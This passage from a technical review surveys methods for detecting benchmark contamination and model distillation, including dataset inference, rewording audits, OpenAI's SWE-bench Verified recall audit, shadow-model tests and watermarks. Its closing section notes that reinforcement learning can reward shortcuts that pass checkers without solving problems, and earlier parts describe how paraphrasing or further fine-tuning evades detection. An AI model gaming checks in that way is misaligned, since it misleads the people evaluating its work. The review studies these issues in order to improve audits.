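Dataset inference does not depend on order. It uses the same scores as membership inference, which are usually too weak to judge a single text, and combines them across a whole collection. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe this procedure:

1. Collect the suspect texts and a set of similar texts that the model cannot have seen.
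2. Compute 52 membership scores for each text, including its loss and Min-K%.
3. On half of the texts, fit a linear formula that combines the scores to separate the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
4. Apply the formula to the other half and use a t-test to compare the averages.

The test statistic is

*t* = (average for suspect texts − average for unseen texts) ÷ √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes. Suppose the averages differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 texts in each group, the p-value is about 0.24, which is no evidence of training. With 1,000 in each, it is about 0.01.

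Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile, the collection used to train them. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. When they compared two groups of unseen texts, the p-value was never below 0.1. They combined ten random splits of the texts under a strict rule that required a p-value below 0.1 on every split.

The unseen texts have to be exactly the same kind as the suspect ones, because in a large sample any small difference, including one in age or style, becomes statistically significant. The Pile's randomly withheld texts meet this condition. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors could use their unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually less polished than the published version.

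The method also needs token probabilities, but Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, developed a version that needs only text, for datasets of instructions paired with answers. They take five open models that never trained on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep only the instructions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's answers. They give these instructions to the suspect model and count how often its answers are closer to those of the fine-tuned copies than to those of the originals. If this happens for more than half of the instructions, they conclude that the model trained on the dataset, without running a t-test or computing a p-value.

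The reference models are necessary because a model can match a dataset's answers without having been trained on that dataset. Before any fine-tuning on one dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 620 answers that closely matched the originals in four of the dataset's categories. After fine-tuning, it gave 1,490.

For each of four datasets, the method correctly classified all 20 models that had trained on it and all 20 that had not. In a harder trial, the models had trained on a different half of the same dataset, and the method wrongly flagged two of 20 models for one dataset, three of 20 for another, and none for the other two. It became unreliable when a developer had used less than half of the dataset. These trials concerned fine-tuning, where a model typically sees each example several times, so they do not show that the method would detect a benchmark that appeared once in pretraining.

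### Comparing old questions with new ones

A contaminated model should do better on a benchmark than on equivalent questions it has never seen. This comparison requires only the model's answers, and it directly estimates how much the score is inflated, which is what an evaluator most wants to know.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares a model's score on a benchmark with its scores on reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, and other benchmarks of the same skill, using other models to correct for differences in difficulty. A drop on the reworded questions suggests that the model memorized the wording, while a drop that appears only on other benchmarks suggests that it learned something specific to the original benchmark. The paper reports very high contamination in Mistral 7B and Yi-34B, and high contamination in Llama 3 70B.

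Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, examined rewording more closely. They wrote two new versions of each question, keeping the facts and the answer the same. Rewording can itself make a question harder. In earlier work they cite, models that had not trained on the HellaSwag benchmark still scored about 21 points lower on its reworded questions. Opoku and Banahene therefore also wrote control questions that had never been public, along with rewordings of those:

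effect of exposure = (public wording − new wordings) − (the same difference for control questions)

The correction assumes that rewording affects the benchmark and control questions about equally, so the margin of error is widened to allow for some mismatch. An audit tested five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school math) and ARC (science). None showed a clear advantage from exposure. But in simulations with a planted ten-point advantage, the full procedure detected it in only 5% to 11% of audits, partly because there were just 40 to 60 control questions per benchmark.

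They then deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the math questions. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained on those questions, compared with similar questions left out of training.

| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on new wordings | Difference visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
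| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the average gain from leaked questions carried over to wordings the models had never seen (95% interval 50% to 113%). The audit compares scores on the original and rewritten questions, so it missed this part of the gain, which raised both. On ARC, where the rewritten questions kept the original answer options, leaking the questions and correct answers to one model raised its accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 points on the rewritten versions, and the audit did not detect the leak.

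One way to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to compare its scores on the benchmark with its scores on new, similar problems. Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k, a set of new problems made to match GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and others scored about the same. A lower score on new problems doesn't prove that the benchmark leaked, because the model may have trained on many problems that resemble the benchmark's.

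### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Investigators can also ask a model to recall a benchmark's answers. The best-known example is the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives a description and the code before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests.

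OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and estimated that it had been added "around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, a tool for building websites; it was added in 4.1. An arbitrary name that the tests require but the description omits works somewhat like an accidental canary, although a model can sometimes infer it from the project's naming habits.

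OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the original human-written fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply, rewrite the system prompt or supply the first words of the tested model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the tested model. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

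OpenAI reports that all three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. It concludes that all of them had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The published examples vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's ID and a request for its contents. It produced the substance of the description and both changed lines of the fix, with the correct line numbers. This is strong evidence that it had seen the fix.
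- **GPT-5.2** received an ID and a hint that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It wrote the two lines that the real fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines *before* the code that looks for a missing username elsewhere, and the real fix puts them after it. GPT-5.2's version could therefore reject valid logins. A model that knew Django well might have worked out this much from the hint.
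- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But these were lines that the fix *deleted*. They had been in the project's public code beforehand, so Claude could have learned them from an older copy without ever seeing the fix.

OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong results, or how often the procedure would flag a task that a model had not seen. The second omission is more serious because GPT-5 knew the answers and could send each model up to 7,500 messages, so the models might have produced a few short fixes from hints or good guesses. OpenAI could have measured the false positive rate by running the same procedure on bugs fixed after the models' training ended.

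The closest thing to a control was SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. OpenAI's procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. The procedure therefore does not give strong results on every coding task. But it is not known whether the models had seen these tasks, and longer fixes are harder to recite even if they were in the training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because a review had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination. Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions.

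### Exposure to the project or to the benchmark

Even perfect recall of a fix does not show that a model trained on SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes are part of popular public projects that AI developers use to teach models to code. Recalling the task IDs doesn't show it either, because they contain the numbers under which the fixes appear on GitHub. Recalling something found only in the benchmark's own files, such as the difficulty rating its creators gave a task, would be better evidence. The source may not matter to an evaluator, since a fix learned from GitHub can inflate the score just as much, but it matters a great deal if someone is accusing the developer of training on the test.

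Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, argue that comparing a model's fix with the original is unreliable, because a model may work out the same fix from the bug report, or remember the idea and write it differently. They instead ask whether the project was in the training data and, if so, whether it already contained the fix.

To answer the first question, they give the model the start of a code snippet and check whether it produces a particular next word. They choose words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context, but that appear in patterns that recur in this project. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing each word, it would get six or more right out of 20 only about 1% of the time. To answer the second, they check whether the project's public history already included the fix at the model's training cutoff, without querying the model.

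This method identified contaminated tasks with an AUC of around 0.9 on three open models with known training data. Wu and colleagues also found evidence that every closed model they examined had been trained on the projects behind SWE-bench Verified.

They then removed the tasks whose fixes had probably been available during training. The leading submission to the benchmark had solved 81% of the removed tasks and 75% of the remaining ones, partly because the remaining tasks included more hard ones. Among tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the submission solved 10 of the 17 removed tasks and 9 of the 25 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among tasks that would take 15 minutes to an hour, it did slightly better on those that remained. For this submission, the evidence that the model had access to the fixes is much stronger than the evidence that they raised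 its score.

### How often the tests are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested three methods on 25 open models. The methods produced 335 verdicts on whether a model had trained on a particular part of a dataset, and 201 of them (60%) were correct. Adding up the paper's results by method gives the following totals.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Main cause of failure |
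|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | The comparison texts differed from the suspect texts |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Benchmarks were too small to produce good artificial comparison texts |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Seen and unseen parts of the same dataset got similar scores |

LLM Dataset Inference, a method from Maini and colleagues, worked well on the Pile, where 28 of its 32 verdicts were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. Many benchmarks have a training part, which developers may train on, and a test part, which they should not. OLMo 2 was trained on the training part of GSM8K, and the method detected this in all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP, which none of the three models had used. This is probably because the training and test questions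 in those two benchmarks differ in style or difficulty. The method was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "no" would have been right in 15.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid the need for unseen real texts by training a small model to generate substitutes. When the generator was trained on only 2,000 documents, a classifier could distinguish its texts from real ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 without using the model under investigation, so the membership scores could add little. When the generator was trained on nearly all the original data, which is more text than benchmarks usually contain, the classifier's AUC fell to about 0.55, and correct verdicts on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

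CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text. The example usually helps a model predict a text from an unfamiliar dataset, but helps less or even hurts if the model has already learned the dataset. The contamination score is the share of texts that the example makes *less* probable. A score above 0.8 indicates contamination, a score below 0.6 indicates none, and scores in between are inconclusive, which this study counted as a failure. On the Pile, CoDeC flagged every part as contaminated, including those the models had not trained on. It can roughly indicate whether a model has learned a type of material, but not whether the developer trained on the test questions.

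Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these results. Even then, all three methods would require gray-box access.

### What a negative result is worth

LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect that seven medical models had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A test gives the same negative result when it misses training as when no training occurred, so the investigator needs to know the test's true positive rate (its power) to interpret a negative result.

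Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate this. Power depends on the number of questions *m*, the share of them that leaked, and how differently the model treats leaked and clean questions:

*e* = |average score of leaked questions − average score of clean questions| ÷ standard deviation of clean questions

For a test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable share is approximately

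smallest share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (*e* × √*m*)

The number 2.486 is the sum of 1.645, which sets the false positive rate, and 0.841, which sets the power. The table gives the smallest detectable share for several values. The AUCs assume that the scores follow normal curves of equal width.

| Strength of the score | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.2 (AUC about 0.56) | 88% | 56% | 39% |
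| *e* = 0.5 (AUC about 0.64) | 35% | 22% | 16% |
| *e* = 1 (AUC about 0.76) | 18% | 11% | 8% |

Many membership scores have an AUC below 0.6 on fair comparisons. If *e* is 0.2, an audit of a 500-question benchmark would miss a leak of 100 questions about three times out of four, so an evaluator could conclude very little from a finding of "no evidence of contamination".

Real audits can be even weaker. Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the number of questions needed for 80% power, but the actual power in nine trials ranged from 1% to 74%. The formula seems to be inaccurate at the small sample sizes it recommended. Simulating the exact test in advance gave much better plans, with power between 79% and 92%.

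The score also depends on what leaked. When Shihab and colleagues added benchmark questions to a small model's training data, *e* increased by about 1.0 for exact copies and 0.7 for paraphrases. Leaking only the answers had no measurable effect on *e*, so an audit that can detect copied questions might be unable to detect leaked answers.

Calculating *e* requires questions known to have leaked and matching clean ones. Outsiders rarely have these for a closed model, but they can report what the test would have detected under stated assumptions.

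### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Many recent models go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which can weaken the evidence of earlier contamination even if the developer isn't trying to hide it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned open models on questions and worked answers from six math and science benchmarks. This raised one model's average score about nine points above its score after clean fine-tuning. Several of the ten tests they tried could initially tell the leaked questions from those left out.

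After reinforcement learning, all ten contamination tests became less accurate. The training had made the model more confident in general, which narrowed the gap in confidence between leaked and unseen questions. Much of the score inflation remained, with the contaminated model scoring 45.6% and a model trained only on clean data scoring 40.5%.

Wang and colleagues also took models that already reasoned well and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with written-out solutions. The models' scores rose sharply, but most contamination tests did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so their confidence no longer showed which questions they had been trained on.

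A developer could also use benchmark questions as practice tasks during reinforcement learning. In short training runs, Wang and colleagues found no significant gain from this over practicing on other questions, though longer runs might produce one. Such contamination would be hard to detect from probabilities, because the model learns from its own attempts and the training data may contain no fixed answer whose probability an investigator could check.

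Comparing scores on old and new questions could still work in these cases, because it tests for inflated scores directly. But the new questions would have to be different problems, not rewordings of the old ones, and the comparison would miss any part of the gain that also raised scores on the new problems.

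## Detecting which model another model was distilled from

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, so that the student produces similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so they want to know when a rival has trained on those answers.

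A student model rarely reproduces its teacher's answers word for word, so investigators look for resemblance. Because any two chatbots resemble each other somewhat, investigators also need to know how closely a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher would resemble it.

### When a model gives a rival's name

The weakest evidence of distillation is that a model gives a rival's name when a user asks what it is. The developer may have trained it on the rival's answers, some of which contained the name, but this can also happen without distillation. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations on the web, and a model trained on them learns that AI assistants often introduce themselves as ChatGPT. Unless post-training teaches the model its own name, it may give the most common one. An app may also be passing the user's question to the rival's model.

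A model's failure to name a rival is equally weak evidence, because a developer can delete the name from the training data or train the model to give a different one. *Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of evidence on nine pairs of small models. One model in each pair had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the other had trained on the same subject without a teacher. A method that used adversarial prompts to reveal a teacher's identity did not pick the distilled model in any pair. Guessing would have picked four or five, so the method probably found no difference between the models, and the researchers probably counted ties as failures. The training answers covered subjects such as code, math and chemistry, so the students were unlikely to learn a teacher's name from them.

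### Recognizing a teacher's style

Models differ in the words they use most often, the length of their answers, and their use of lists and headings. An investigator can collect answers from several candidate teachers, train a classifier to identify which model wrote each one, and then run it on the suspect model's answers. If the classifier consistently attributes them to one candidate, that candidate may be the teacher.

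Li and colleagues report 88% accuracy for a classifier of this type, but this is an average over four subject areas of unequal size. The classifier was right on seven of the nine pairs, and random guessing would get at least seven right about 9% of the time. It did no better than chance on code, perhaps because the rules of a programming language leave less room for style.

A classifier that recognizes a teacher model perfectly may still fail to recognize its students. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that classifiers could easily tell distilled students from their teachers in three model families. In two of them, the teacher and student were easier to tell apart than two ordinary models from the same family.

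*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) measured how much more a student model behaves like its teacher after distillation. Hasan trained two small models on 4,000 answers from larger models of the same family, then trained classifiers to tell the teacher's answers from the student's on 1,000 other prompts. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

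| Student and classifier | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen, RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama, DistilBERT | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama, RoBERTa | 65.7% | 49.9% |

In a separate test on Qwen, a Llama model saw both answers to each prompt and tried to pick the teacher's. In cases where it made the same choice after the answers were swapped, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.1%. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical subjects and prompts with typos or other noise.

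Distillation therefore moved these students toward their teachers. But Hasan compared each student only with itself before training, not with the same student trained on another model's answers. The results therefore do not show how much the students moved toward their own teachers in particular and how much toward the style of larger chatbots in general.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is still useful to an investigator. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) concludes that it is quite difficult to tell from a single model whether it had a teacher, but easier if an earlier version is available. With only black-box access, the investigator can then ask which candidate teacher could explain the change between versions. The earlier version needs to predate the distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026)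 points out that such a version may not be available, and that mistakenly using one from after distillation can hide the effect.

Coding agents also have habits in how they work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 recorded attempts at coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by a student model trained on its attempts. The student used all of the teacher's types of action, but this is only one pair of models, and two unrelated agents with the same tools would also share many actions. The student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so copying the teacher's procedure more closely had little to do with success.

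### Comparing a suspect with models of known origin

A similarity score cannot say how often an innocent model would score as high. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate this with reference models, which they call shadow models. The test assumes that the teacher's owner has found the suspect's questions in its logs:

1. Take 500 of these questions, with the teacher's written reasoning and a standard answer for each.
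2. Train 50 reference models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on the standard answers. Each model sees a random half of the questions.
3. Measure how well every reference model and the suspect predict the teacher's reasoning, token by token.
4. For each question, calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect's score as in LiRA, with the distilled and independent models as the two groups.
5. Add up the logarithms of these ratios over all the questions.

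The total is

Λ = sum over questions of log [*p*(suspect's score, if distilled) ÷ *p*(suspect's score, if independent)]

The investigator then ranks the suspect's total against those of the 50 independent models. If it is higher than all 50, the p-value is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02.

Chen and Du used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as the teacher and a Llama model with 3 billion as the student. At a significance level of 0.02, the test detected every distilled model. A single question was weak evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. If the questions were independent, adding up 500 of them would widen the gap to about 14 standard deviations, so a perfect result is plausible even if the questions overlap a good deal.

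The bigger problem is that the independent models used as controls were trained on standard answers, not on another model's reasoning. A competitor that had never used Qwen might have been trained on reasoning from a different teacher or on its own reasoning. This could also make Qwen's reasoning easier for it to predict, so the test might flag it by mistake. Adding reference models distilled from other teachers would show how often this happens.

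Chen and Du tested whether a student could evade detection by training on paraphrased reasoning. These students' scores fell between those of the two groups of reference models, and were lower still when a different model, rather than the teacher, wrote the paraphrases. The test still flagged all of these students at a significance level of 0.05, this time with 20 reference models in each group. Training the distilled reference models on paraphrases too restored a clear separation, but an investigator would have to suspect paraphrasing to try this.

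The test also assumes that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the investigator, and it would be expensive to run on a large commercial model. One version counts how often the suspect's next token matches the teacher's, so it does not need token probabilities. However, this version requires the suspect to continue the teacher's reasoning from every position, which few chat products allow.

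### Reading routing patterns through proxy models

Li and colleagues propose looking for habits in how a model processes text. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which have many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them (eight of 256 in DeepSeek-R1). Li and colleagues argue that a student inherits some of the teacher's routing habits, such as which kinds of prompts use the same experts.

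An outsider cannot see a closed model's routing. Li and colleagues therefore collected the teacher's answers to 280 prompts and trained a proxy, an open mixture-of-experts model called Moonlight, to imitate them. They did the same for each student, then compared the proxies on two measures:

- specialization = how often each expert handles prompts from each subject
- collaboration = how often each pair of experts works on the same input

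Expert numbering is arbitrary, so the method first looks for the matching that makes the two proxies most alike. It then measures the remaining distance and picks the student whose proxy is closer to the teacher's.

With access only to text, the method picked the distilled student in all nine pairs (100%), but that result is also consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 72%. The control in each pair had the same architecture and subjects as the distilled student but no teacher. The method also relied on the fact that exactly one model in each pair was distilled. An investigator with a single commercial model has no such guarantee and would need a threshold with a known false positive rate, which the study does not provide.

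The researchers did slightly worse when they read the students' routing directly, choosing correctly in eight pairs. They suggest that using the same type of proxy for teacher and student makes the comparison more precise, though a difference of one pair could be chance. A proxy trained on text can only learn what the text contains, so its routing is better understood as a measure of the student's style than of its internal workings. Because all the students had the same teacher, the study does not show that the method could distinguish a student of DeepSeek-R1 from a student of another reasoning model.

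### Watermarks that pass to the student

The owner of a teacher model can watermark its answers to help detect students distilled from them. A secret key and the last few tokens guide the random choice of each new token, and a student trained on these answers picks up traces of the pattern. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes another way to mark a teacher's answers and test students for the mark.

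The older way to find such traces is to count how often the suspect writes tokens that the key favors. Chang and colleagues instead ask which key the suspect's text most resembles:

1. Generate answers from the teacher with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that the owner never used in its product.
2. For each key, calculate how a small open model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. The result is a direction, called a gradient.
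3. Calculate the same kind of direction for the suspect's answers to other questions.
4. Remove the parts that ordinary models have in common, such as those related to solving math problems.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. As with a canary, the random choice of the key limits false positives, so the test does not need suitable control models. Chang and colleagues still trained 50 students on unwatermarked answers from the same teacher, and the test flagged none of them.

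Researchers trained 1,200 watermarked student models, 50 from each of 24 open models, on math solutions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had learned little math, so a developer would gain little by copying them.

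Detection was much less reliable when the conditions changed. The table shows the share of students that the new test detected at a false positive rate of 1%. The first five rows come from an experiment where only the test questions changed, and the last three from one where the students received more training.

| Condition | One preceding token | Three preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the collection used in training | 100% | 83% |
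| Other competition math | 74% | 38% |
| Grade-school math | 14% | 10% |
| Code | 5% | 4% |
| General chat | 1% | 1% |
| Later fine-tuning on multilingual math | 16% | 4% |
| Later fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 1% |
| Later reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the evidence from the text. It also made the students better at math, so even a developer who knew nothing about the watermark would have good reason to do it. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training had a similar effect on the evidence. A different test could still identify most of the fine-tuned students, but it requires the weights and the original training text, and a closed model's developer is unlikely to provide either.

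An owner also has to guess which subject the rival copied. For example, a negative result on chat questions provides almost no evidence about whether the student learned math from the teacher.

### Mixed teachers and shared ancestors

Developers often combine training answers from several sources. With the three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training answers were watermarked, but it detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. The remaining answers came from the same teacher without a watermark, so the results might differ for a mixture of teachers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* studies only one teacher at a time and leaves mixtures to future work.

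Because of this weakness, a model that happened to train on a few watermarked answers from the web would probably not be flagged. A positive result therefore suggests that watermarked text made up a substantial part of some stage of a model's training.

Shared ancestry is a problem for every test based on resemblance. If company B distills a model from company A's, and company C distills its own from B's, C's model may resemble A's even though C never used it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* warns that real candidate teachers may have learned from each other in this way, which makes it hard even to establish the correct answer for a trial. Controlled experiments avoid the problem by using pairs of models known to be unrelated, but these pairs are less like the commercial models people want to investigate.

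Traces of a teacher can also survive later training by other groups. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* examined public models that different groups had made by further training models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It found the teacher's signature even in a line of models that generate text by diffusion, a different process from the teacher's. A new model built from one of these descendants may therefore inherit DeepSeek's habits even if its developer never queried DeepSeek.

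Data vendors create the same difficulty. Two companies may buy training examples from one vendor that generated them with a third company's model. Both companies' models would then resemble the third company's, and perhaps each other. Even a watermark would show only that the training data contained the teacher's text, not who collected it or whether the buyer knew its source.

### Which traits students inherit

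If students always inherited their teacher's unusual opinions or refusals, an investigator could look for those instead of style. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether students inherit political censorship. They work at CTGT, a company that sells AI to financial firms and released the student models with the report.

The student model, gpt-oss-120b, learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often avoids subjects that are sensitive in China. Yu and colleagues wrote paired questions, such as one about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from other companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese questions than on the matching ones. The student's gap was 0.4 points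 before distillation and −1.4 afterward, so the censorship did not transfer.

The training data covered only finance, and a student trained on the teacher's political answers might well have learned to avoid the same subjects. Even so, an investigator cannot rule out distillation just because a model lacks the teacher's refusals. Better performance is not reliable evidence of distillation either, since a control model trained on its own corrected answers matched the DeepSeek-taught model on financial reasoning.

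A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, after a model that preferred owls passed on the preference through lists of numbers. They observed the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) extends such experiments to several preferences at once. The researchers instruct a teacher to love a particular animal and plant, remove any answers that mention them, and train a student on the rest. They report that more data can make the hidden preferences easier to detect in the student.

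The CTGT result is consistent with this pattern, because DeepSeek V4 Flash and gpt-oss-120b come from different companies. The pattern also makes hidden traits less useful as evidence against a competitor, since competitors usually start from different base models.

### What the teacher's own logs add

Unlike outsiders, the teacher's owner has records of who sent the questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reports that the companies used resellers.

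| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
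| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Unlike the results of testing the student, this evidence identifies the people who collected the answers and cannot be explained by shared ancestry or a common style. It can also reveal uses that leave little of the teacher's wording in the student. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from scores and may never see a sentence that Claude wrote. Li and colleagues leave detecting this kind of distillation to future work.

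But the logs show only that someone collected answers, not that a model was trained on them. Anthropic infers from the prompts how the companies used the answers. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect on a trained model, since Chang and colleagues trained each student on only 1,900 solutions. Outsiders must also trust Anthropic's account, because the announcement does not include the logs. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and cites distillation as a reason to support US controls on chip exports.

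In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic had accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

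The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied accusations of this kind and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reported. In July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Neither statement came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

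Sometimes the people who trained a student model have published how they did it. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models.

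These papers name both teacher and student, so they are stronger evidence than any of the tests. But they are evidence only about the projects they describe, and the first student was a university's modified version of Qwen, not a model Alibaba released.

None of this evidence establishes how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Resolving this would require training the same models without the American models' answers and comparing the results, which only the developers could do.

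## Signs of reinforcement learning and preference tuning in outputs

A student model can copy its teacher's habits, many of which come from the teacher's own post-training. Preference tuning rewards answers that raters like, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards answers that pass an automated test. The two methods should therefore produce different patterns in a model's outputs, and investigators try to infer from these patterns which method was used.

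### What each method rewards

Preference tuning starts with a request, an answer that raters chose and one that they rejected. In one common method, the developer first trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chat model then writes its own answers, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring ones more likely. A simpler method, DPO, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

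Preference tuning reinforces whatever tends to distinguish the answers raters choose, including traits they never meant to reward. If raters tend to choose long answers, answers with headings or answers that agree with the user, the model will probably produce more of all three. Its answers may also become less varied as training favors a style that scores well.

On checkable tasks, the model makes several attempts at each problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt with the others:

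advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass, no attempt is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

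How an attempt reads does not affect whether it passes the checker, so the method can encourage anything that helps a model pass, such as long reasoning, guesses about hidden tests, or shortcuts that pass without solving the problem.

### Reduced variety

In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) measured how varied a small open model's answers were at each stage of training on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

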